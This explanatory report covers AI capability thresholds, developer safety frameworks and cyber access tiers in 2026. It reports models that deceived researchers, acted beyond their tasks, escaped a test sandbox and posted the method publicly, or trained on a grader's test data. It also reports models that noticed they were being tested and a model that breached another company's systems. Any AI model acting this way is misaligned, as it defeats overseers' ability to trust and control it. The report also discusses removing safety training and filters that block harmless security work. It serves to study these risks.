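# Capability thresholds in AI: how they change who gets access, who decides and who is responsible

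## What changes when an AI model crosses a capability threshold?

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which an AI model requires new safeguards, limits or duties. AI companies and some governments set these thresholds for abilities that could do severe harm if misused, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. The subject became practical in 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI, two American companies that train some of the most capable models, had built models so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the companies began giving different versions to different customers, and the US government intervened over who could use them.

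### The parties in the chain

Many people use a model without dealing with the company that trained it. For example, a small software company might rent a model and use it to build a coding assistant that it sells to banks. That supply chain has five parties, and each controls something different.

| Party | In the example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (EU law calls it the provider) | The company that trained the model | The model's abilities, the safeguards around it, and who may have it at all |
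| Cloud platform | A company such as Amazon's AWS that sells access to the model | Customer accounts, billing and the machines |
| Downstream developer | The maker of the coding assistant | The choice of model, the instructions that go with each request, the files and tools within the model's reach |
| Deployer | The bank | Which staff get the assistant and which code they may show it |
| End user | A programmer at the bank | The request, and what happens to the answer |

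Suppose the programmer asks the assistant to look for security holes in a piece of code. The assistant sends the request, the relevant files and its own instructions to the cloud platform, which passes them to the model. The developer's filters may stop the request before any answer comes back. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic tightened those filters at the end of June and warned that they would catch more harmless coding and debugging requests. A coding assistant can therefore get worse even if neither the software company nor the bank has changed anything.

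Cloud platforms have limited discretion over who can use the models they offer. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, reached AWS customers only as a restricted preview, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). When Anthropic withdrew two later models that June, AWS said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", as reported in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Going through a platform can also reduce a customer's access. OpenAI warned in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it might limit its more permissive models for customers who use third-party platforms, because it knows less about who they are and what they want.

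### Thresholds, safeguards and dual use

A threshold can be based on compute, risk or capability. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, compares these options. A compute threshold counts the computation used in training. This is easy to measure, but some small models may turn out to be dangerous and some large ones harmless. A risk threshold sets the probability and size of harm that society will accept, as aviation regulators do for catastrophic failures per flight hour. Risk is closest to what people care about, but nobody has the data to estimate it well for AI. Capability thresholds fall between the two on both counts. The Forum's example is a model that can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. The Forum acknowledges that a threshold based only on capability can miss how people will use a system after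 its release, which is what much of the argument about access concerns.

The Forum defines a capability threshold as the point where a model may pose unacceptable risk *absent mitigation*. So a developer whose model crosses one can still release it if the safeguards against misuse are good enough. Developers monitor use, ban accounts and train models to refuse some requests. They also run classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that check requests and answers and block some of them. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that dangerous ones are less likely to get through. It made this safety margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and said it knew the false alarms would frustrate users.

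False alarms fall on legitimate users because finding software flaws is a dual-use capability, one that serves defence and research as well as attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A maintainer might send it to fix the flaws, and an attacker might send the same words to exploit them. A classifier that sees only the text has little basis for telling the two apart. Knowing who sent the request would help, though a verified professional can also turn out to be an attacker.

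That is the reasoning behind access tiers. An access tier is a class of users who get the same version of a model under the same safeguards and conditions. For example, Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive security work. The second kind of arrangement is usually called trusted access. It gives users fuller use of a model's risky abilities after someone has checked their identity and purpose.

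### Hosted models and open weights

None of this works unless the developer stays between the user and the model. A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. A developer that hosts its model keeps the file and lets customers send requests over the internet, so every request passes through machines that the developer or its cloud partner runs. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists hosting's benefits: the developer can monitor use, cap the number of requests, detect and investigate abuse, cut off a customer, improve the safeguards or retire the model. The developer can also act quickly. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive at 5:21 pm and announced the same day that it was disabling two models for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic, 2026).

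An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer has no control over downloaded copies. Anyone who has a copy can retrain it, remove its safeguards, connect it to other software and pass it on, and the developer may never find out. Removing the safeguards is cheap. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Safety tests on the original model are therefore little evidence of how safe altered copies are.

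Toh and Jain argue against open release of the most capable models, but they acknowledge that it has substantial benefits. People can run open-weight models privately, adapt them to languages that large companies neglect, audit them independently, and depend less on a few suppliers. The last benefit matters a lot here because a developer that can withdraw a model from an attacker can also withdraw it from the bank in the example, and a government can order the developer to do so.

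Hosting a model also gives the developer incomplete control. Toh and Jain cite a second experiment, in which Zhan and colleagues removed the protections from a hosted model through the developer's own fine-tuning service, which lets customers retrain a model on their data. The developer of a hosted model can at least detect this and shut it down, but only if it can see the activity. Some business customers have zero data retention terms in their contracts, under which the developer keeps no record of their requests or the model's answers. Anthropic required 30 days of retention for Fable 5 so that it could study attempts to get round the safeguards, and admitted that the change was a disadvantage with customers.

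### The central idea, and three questions

Below a capability threshold, everyone gets the same model on standard terms. Prices and usage limits vary, but the developer doesn't ask customers to prove what they do for a living. Above the threshold, access depends on who is asking, more organizations take part in decisions, and each party takes on more responsibilities. OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

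This is a tendency, and companies can respond to a threshold in different ways. OpenAI classed GPT-5.4 as "high" in cyber capability under its own safety framework but still judged its safeguards good enough for broad release. It reserved a more permissive variant, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for vetted defenders. A week earlier, Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview off general sale and shared it with a dozen or so launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, in a programme that Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes. The two companies had similar worries but restricted access to different degrees, partly as a matter of judgement and perhaps partly because the models differed.

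Crossing a threshold raises three separate questions. The first is who decides on access. If the bank's security team wants the version that searches for flaws without constant refusals, the developer or a government agency might make the decision, and they may not weigh the same things. The second is how responsibility is shared. If a programmer at the bank uses the assistant to attack somebody else's system, the developer could perhaps have blocked the request, the software company could have noticed it, and the bank could have been more careful about who had the tool. The third is what terms apply to the customer, including the identity checks and record-keeping it must accept and how much warning it gets if the model becomes unavailable.

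Deciding who gets access to a model doesn't settle who makes the decisions or who is responsible, and the same is true of the other two questions. OpenAI, for instance, lets users with trusted access do more with the model, but tells them that its usage policies, including the rules against data theft and malware, still apply.

### From GPT-2 to the Seoul commitments

Developers withheld models well before access tiers existed. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, but declined to publish it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news, online impersonation and automated spam among the possible abuses. The company instead released a much smaller version, about 8% of the full size according to MIT Technology Review. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions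 over time so that people could study each one before the next release. It also shared the largest versions early with partners in AI and security research.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 weights that November. It reported that readers in a survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, and that small difference made the company more comfortable releasing the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" in practice. The delay may have prevented some harm, or there may have been little harm to prevent, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

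Staged release mostly controlled when people got a model, and by the end everyone had all of it. Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) proposed a more lasting arrangement, in which the developer never hands the system over but allows "controlled, arm's length interactions" with it. The developer has to restrict how people use the system and stop them from modifying it to get around those restrictions. GPT-2's staged release doesn't meet that definition, because each stage released another set of weights that could not be taken back. The early sharing with research partners looks more like the access tiers of 2026, because it depended on who was asking.

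Thresholds became an international commitment in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to publish a safety framework explaining how it would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds of their own.

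The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments where it sees fit. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed them at the time but said that regulation would have to accompany them. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that by December 2025 four more companies had signed and twelve companies had published safety policies, nine of which contained capability thresholds. The Seoul text covers whether a company may release a model but not how it sorts its users, an issue that became prominent in 2026.

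### 2026 in outline

- 5 February: OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme of fuller access for verified users.
- 7 April: Anthropic announced Project Glasswing and limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations.
- 14 April: OpenAI added further access tiers and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber.
- 2 June: President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, which set up voluntary government review of the most cyber-capable models.
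- 9 June: Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners.
- 12 June: The US government barred foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disabled them for everyone.
- 26 June: The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.
- 30 June: The government lifted the export controls on both models.
- 1 July: Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide.
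- 1 August: Deadline for federal agencies to define a "covered frontier model" under the June order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.
- 6 October: Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three access tiers.

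## How are thresholds set, and how does anyone know a model has crossed one?

### Compute, capability and risk

Compute, capability and risk thresholds each require measuring something different. Developers can calculate training compute before training begins. Training a language model takes roughly six floating-point operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25. But training compute is a poor measure of danger because it doesn't account for better training methods, tools added after training or the computation a model uses while answering.

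Compute works best as a first filter. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU law, applies to the models those laws cover, which are defined partly by compute. How a covered model is handled then depends on what it can do.

A risk threshold requires testing the model and forecasting how many people would try to do harm, how far they would get without AI, how often the safeguards would stop them, and how much harm a successful attempt would do. OpenAI counts an incident as severe if it kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, and Anthropic uses the same figures for regulatory purposes. Developers tend to describe probability in words instead of numbers. Anthropic judged one biological risk from Claude Mythos Preview to be "very low but not negligible", which could mean one in a thousand or one in a million.

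### From a limit on risk to a threshold on ability

Developers can use a threat model, a step-by-step account of how harm would come about, to turn a limit on risk into a threshold on ability. In a made-up example, a government will accept a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that somebody starts a catastrophic epidemic with AI's help, and its analysts expect ten serious attempts a year. Each attempt can then have at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance of success. The analysts next ask where most attempts fail. If groups fail because they have no expert to catch their mistakes, a model that can do the expert's job might raise the chance of success above the limit, so "can do the expert's job" becomes the threshold. If they fail because they have no laboratory, the same model adds much less risk, and the threshold should be based on a different ability.

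Nobody has good numbers for how many attacks would be attempted or how likely they are to succeed, so in practice companies describe the attacker, the harm and the obstacle without calculating the risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, does this in its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The attacker is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. To cause harm at least on the scale of COVID-19, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold when it can substitute for that specialist, compared with what the team could have done using the best AI of 2023.

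Under an earlier wording, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" such a team. In April 2026 Anthropic conceded that, read very literally, this wording already covered Mythos Preview and many other models. It rewrote the threshold in May. The new wording describes the danger better, but Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview against the old one while already expecting to replace it.

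### The companies' frameworks

Anthropic's policy has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one concerns AI that automates research. A model crosses the lower weapons threshold if it can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic says that for such a model it will maintain classifiers (with exemptions only for trusted users), outside testing, bounties for people who find ways around the protections, and security against theft of the weights.

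Under the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it reached a threshold before the right safeguards were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still had a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection. Version 3.0, in February 2026, separated what Anthropic will do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry, and the company now says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers pause and others don't, the least careful will determine how fast AI is developed. The argument has some force, but it fits awkwardly with the Seoul commitments, in which each company promised to hold back a model that no safeguard could make acceptable.

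None of the four thresholds is for cyber, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does have one, alongside its categories for biological and chemical abilities and AI self-improvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists the five criteria OpenAI used to choose these categories: the danger has to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. The two top levels are High and Critical. A High model can go on general sale if OpenAI judges the safeguards good enough, as it did with GPT-5.4.

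OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach the Critical threshold. A model qualifies if it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help. (A zero-day exploit is code that breaks in through a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about.) It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a goal.

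OpenAI published that announcement on 7 August 2026 because it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level. It began moving Astra's testing into isolated environments with restricted network access, added protection for the weights, put automated monitors on every use of the model as an agent, and paused work that did not yet meet the new rules. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Astra was only part of the reason, because another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that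 OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after both events. No customer had Astra yet, so OpenAI's own researchers were the first to lose access to it.

The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 accompanies the older document, which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation. The new framework sets out three tiers each for cyber attacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control, but none yet for harmful manipulation. The top cyber tier repeats the Critical wording almost exactly. In biology, a model reaches the second tier if it helps novices make known threats meaningfully more than the tools available in 2021 did. Anthropic uses 2023 as its baseline, so the same model should look somewhat more dangerous on OpenAI's scale than on Anthropic's.

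OpenAI decides in advance that certain test scores suggest a model may have reached a new capability tier. A low score on some of these tests counts as evidence that it hasn't. If the score is high, OpenAI looks at expert testing and other evidence before making what it calls a "holistic judgment". When it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as if it had.

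In its Frontier Safety Framework, which dates from 2024, Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It sets them by working out how a model could cause severe harm and the least capability it would need to do so. The levels cover biological misuse, cyber misuse and automated AI research, and the company added harmful manipulation in September 2025. It runs early-warning tests meant to catch a model before it reaches a level, so there is time to prepare security and safeguards.

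### How Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic explained its Mythos Preview decision at length in a system card, the report on testing that accompanies a new model. Early training results looked strong enough that the company, for the first time, delayed wide internal use of a model for 24 hours to run alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Staff got an early version on 24 February.

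For the automated biology tests, Anthropic ran several snapshots of the model, including one with its safeguards removed, and reported the highest score. It had already set the score it would consider notable on each test.

| Test | Result | Level Anthropic considered notable |
|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen experts rate the model's help with a weapons scenario from 0 to 4 | Median of 2; nobody gave a 4 | Median of 2 for the lower threshold; 4s from a third of the experts for the higher one |
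| PhD biologists write a protocol for recovering a known virus, with 18 possible critical failures | 4.3 failures on average (6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6) | Fewer than 1.8 |
| Two long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.94 | Above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.574 | Expert average of 0.221 |
| Prediction and design of biological sequences | Better than three quarters of 57 human specialists, worse than the best | The top quarter; the best human |

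The model scored above the marks on the automated tasks but fell well short in the protocol trial, where no participant produced a complete protocol. The trials were small, with 12 people using Mythos Preview and 6 using only the internet. In an earlier trial, people using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than people using its successor, perhaps because they had four days instead of three.

Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the lower threshold, and applied the matching safeguards anyway. It decided the model had not crossed the higher one, mainly because experts found the model good at combining published knowledge but poor at judging which ideas would work. It believed catastrophic risk from novel weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

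The threshold for automated research was harder to assess. The test is roughly whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had used a set of research tasks to rule this out, but Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, exceeded the marks for top human performance on all of them. The tasks could no longer rule it out, so the company turned to other evidence. Its measure of general ability had been rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times faster than before, depending on where the analysts split the trend. Researchers told the company that the gains came from human work. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it even odds of doing so after three more months of work on its tools. Staff put their own productivity gain at about fourfold, and Anthropic estimated that the gain would have to be roughly ten times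 larger to double overall progress.

Anthropic based the decision mostly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers. Anthropic said it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

The cyber results were clearer. Anthropic ran 35 challenges from Cybench, a set of hacking contest puzzles, and Mythos Preview solved each one in all ten attempts. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real software, it scored 83%, against 67% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic also gave it crashes from an old version of the Firefox browser to turn into working attacks on the browser's JavaScript engine, with some of the usual defences switched off. Mythos Preview did this reliably and could use four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 had succeeded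 twice in several hundred attempts and could use only one. Outside testers found that an early version of Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on a simulated industrial system and could not find a new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox, a sealed-off test computer.

Anthropic then limited the model to partners working on defence. Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the company had worried most about the model's ability to build exploits and chain them into complete attacks. But the Responsible Scaling Policy had no cyber threshold, so it could hardly have required the restriction, and a footnote in the system card confirms that it didn't. The best-known access restriction of 2026 therefore came from Anthropic's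 judgement of what the model could do, not from the model crossing a threshold in the strict sense of a level set in advance.

### Epoch AI's outside review

When a company says its product is too dangerous to sell, the claim also advertises the product. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* reports that some security experts were sceptical and that Bruce Schneier called the affair a marketing stunt. It adds that the argument for restricting Mythos fails if older models can do largely the same things.

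Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined public results from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit building, into one index and plotted models on it by date. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. So there was a real jump in exploitation ability, although its size is quite uncertain.

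The models had looked closer than they were for two reasons. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about level with GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April. Models were also scoring close to the maximum on many of the tests in the first comparisons. The gaps are wide on harder tests. In a set of end-to-end attack exercises from the security firm Irregular, Mythos Preview completed 29.2%, Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed none.

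The case for a jump in *finding* flaws is weaker. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million of credits for using the model, and a large search with an older model might have found many of the same flaws. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

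Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws matter. It thought this might still make a practical difference, since people have to check whatever a model reports.

Epoch AI's review is not fully independent, because many of the scores came from the developers' own documents and Epoch AI had tested the model for Anthropic before release. But the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests and also found a step up from earlier models, at a time when capabilities were already improving fast. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner tasks, while Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers told it to and gave it access. The evidence supports Anthropic's concern about exploits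 better than it supports the broader claim of a leap in every cyber skill.

### Where the tests go wrong

Once models score near a test's maximum, the test is saturated and can't separate a capable model from a much more capable one. This happens quickly. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag hacking exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). A test that could rule out a dangerous level of capability in summer may be nearly useless by the following spring, and harder tests take time to build. The effective maximum can also be well below 100%. Epoch AI put it at 65% on one exploit benchmark, because many of the software flaws being tested probably can't lead to full control of the target program.

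**Weak elicitation.** Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, and the result depends heavily on the set-up. In a test reported in the Mythos Preview system card, Opus 4.6 sped up a piece of code 190-fold with the standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop, and 427-fold with an experimental one. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of expert work and a 300-fold speed-up with forty, so changing the scaffold moved the same model from below the eight-hour mark to above the forty-hour mark. Anthropic also discovered that a bug had limited how much text some models could take in during these tests. In a 2024 statement still on its website, it admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026).

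**Changes after release.** Even a well-run test measures a model only as it was at the time. Users later connect it to new tools, and some retrain it. OpenAI therefore treats a one-off test as a lower bound on the capabilities people may get from a model. Anthropic's first policy went further and called for a sixfold safety margin between a model and the next threshold. The company dropped that figure in 2024, explaining that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how big the margin should be.

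**Models that notice the test.** Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and, in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural suite, found signs that it was privately considering whether it was being tested. In one research task, the model found the test data that the grader was using and trained on it, so Anthropic discarded the affected runs. Such cheating raises scores, whereas a model that behaves better because it suspects a test looks safer than it is. A model can fake good behaviour more easily than an ability it lacks, so awareness of being tested is probably a bigger problem for alignment tests than for hacking tests.

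Anthropic chooses the tests for its own models, runs most of them and interprets the results, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Outside bodies, including METR and government testers, also take part. But Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, and so helps determine whether the review is compulsory. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that elects a majority of the directors) also see the reports, and the Trust can ask for a review at any time. For Mythos Preview, the most direct evidence that AI had not driven the faster progress came from interviews with the researchers involved, and Anthropic admitted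 that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

Most of these errors lead to underestimates. Weak elicitation and later improvements make a model look less able in tests than it will be in practice, and a developer with a product to sell has reason to accept a low result. Saturation instead leaves a developer unable to rule anything out. The developer may then be more cautious, as with Astra, or fall back on staff judgement, as with Mythos Preview and automated research.

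### A release stopped by alignment tests

Capability thresholds also leave out how a model tends to behave, which is what stopped a release in September 2026. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra early that month and planned to follow it in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was supposed to be better at handling tasks without human help. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the new model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), drawing on The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers during internal testing and had acted beyond its assigned tasks.

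Access tiers would have been little use here. They keep a dangerous ability away from people who might misuse it, but a deceptive model is also a problem for honest customers, and checking their identity doesn't solve it. A bank's security team could pass every check and still find that the assistant had opened systems nobody told it to open.

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released but also as the one that probably posed the greatest alignment risk, because a more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong. When a tester asked early versions to break out of a test environment, they did, and then posted details of the method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic still released the final version to its partners, but warned them not to use it where reckless actions could do harm that was hard to reverse.

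OpenAI had tiers for what it calls loss of control, but they mostly describe what a model can do, such as evading monitoring, and the company labels most of them exploratory. They would have given an outsider little help in predicting the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. That decision was cautious and probably expensive, but it depended on a standard that OpenAI applied to itself, and different managers might have applied it differently.

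### Should thresholds be vague?

Anthropic defends loose wording on practical grounds. It used to specify its evaluations in advance but stopped in 2024, because fixed tests can miss new dangers or set off an alarm too early, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid. Mythos Preview is perhaps the best evidence for this position, because a company that did only what its written thresholds required could have put the model on general sale. Judgement also lets a developer act on suspicion, as OpenAI did in August when it tightened controls on Astra without proof that the model was Critical.

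The case against is that nobody outside can check the result. Two honest assessors could disagree, for example, about whether Mythos Preview would have been Critical under OpenAI's rules. The model found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, which seems close to the threshold. But the rule refers to "many" systems and "hardened" ones, and the model had failed against a well-configured sandbox. The 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the High cyber threshold vague as well, and criticized it for depending on automation when AI might make human hackers far more effective well before it replaced them. It also found it very unclear how much assurance would be enough for the safeguards.

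Anthropic acknowledges in its own policy that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It revised the automated-research threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and said the idea had proved difficult to define precisely. Both revisions may well have been improvements. But if a company can reword a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders have trouble telling whether the company has corrected the threshold or weakened it. Those outsiders include customers trying to predict whether next year's model will be on general sale. Government thresholds do not necessarily solve this, since the US threshold for cyber-capable models relies on a classified benchmark from the National Security Agency.

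The best arguments for flexibility support letting a developer be *more* careful than its tests require. They are a much weaker defence of judging a model to be below a threshold when it has passed every test meant to rule out the capability, as happened with Mythos Preview and automated research. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the tests and pass marks beforehand, treat a model that reaches those marks as over the threshold, and let the developer argue otherwise to somebody who doesn't work for it. OpenAI's practice with Astra comes close to the first half of that. On the second half, Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough, though in 2026 its own executives still made that decision for its models.

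## How do AI companies sort users into access tiers?

By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had similar access tiers for their cyber-capable models. Anyone can use a general version, which refuses some security requests or passes them to a weaker model. People and organisations that verify their identity can get a version that helps with more defensive work. Firms and in-house teams that attack systems with the owner's permission can apply for a version that helps with those attacks. The two companies' approaches had differed much more in April, when Anthropic had picked about 50 organisations to use its strongest model and OpenAI was preparing to verify thousands of people, many of them through a website.

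### Project Glasswing

Anthropic limited its first access tier for Claude Mythos Preview to named organizations. According to Anthropic, the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The other members built or maintained critical software, and partners used the model to search their own code for flaws. Anthropic set the price at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

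On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. A successful attack on any member's software could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. A small hospital would have had little chance of joining on these terms, but it would still benefit if the makers of its software joined and fixed its flaws.

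Anthropic expected other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without safeguards against misuse. It wanted the makers of important software to prepare before that happened. It also wrote that a general release would need safeguards that were both strong and precise, and that, as far as it knew, no one had developed these yet, including Anthropic itself. One week later it released Fable 5 to the public. This was consistent with what it had written only because it gave up some precision and accepted more false alarms.

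### One model, two sets of filters

Fable and Mythos differ only in their filters. At the June launch, Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). Anthropic argued that passing a blocked request to Opus 4.8 is much better for the user than refusing it.

Anthropic's early data showed that more than 95% of sessions never fell back to Opus, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5. The classifiers could interrupt a security engineer often, even if an accountant might never notice them. Anthropic also ran hacking evaluations with the fallback turned off. The classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, but nobody in those tests was trying to get around them.

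Anthropic has since narrowed the filters. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, customers can use that version to find vulnerabilities, but it still passes several other kinds of security work to an Opus model, including exploit writing, penetration testing (attacking a system with permission, to test its defences) and searching compiled programs for flaws. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, should see about 60% fewer interruptions per session than with Fable 5. The biology filters now trigger 85% less often on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology, but research questions still go to Opus.

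According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the current version of the model falls back to Opus 4.8 for blocked cyber requests and to the newer Opus 5 for blocked biology requests. Companies that call the model from their own software have to set up the fallback themselves.

Security specialists had mixed views of the split. Poireault (2026), in *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All*, quotes Douglas McKee of the security firm Rapid7, who expected Fable to become "the everyday workhorse" and Mythos to remain a power tool for vetted teams. Andrew Rubin, who runs the security firm Illumio, objected that attackers would ignore the interface and go "straight after the capability itself". His objection identifies a real difference from Glasswing, under which outsiders could not send requests to Mythos Preview. Every Fable customer uses a model that still has the dangerous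 abilities, and Anthropic relies on its filters and the model's training to stop customers from using them.

### The routes to Mythos

Customers can now use Mythos through either of two verification programmes or through a product that runs the model in the background.

The Cyber Verification Program began with a single level, which covered only Opus and Sonnet models. According to one customer's approval email of 2 September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic would no longer block basic penetration testing, red teaming (playing the attacker in an exercise) or bug bounty work by default. It would still block ransomware, mass data theft and command-and-control infrastructure (the servers attackers use to control machines they have taken over). The approval covered one account and only the uses described in the application, so an employee who signed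 in to a different workspace would face the same blocks as before.

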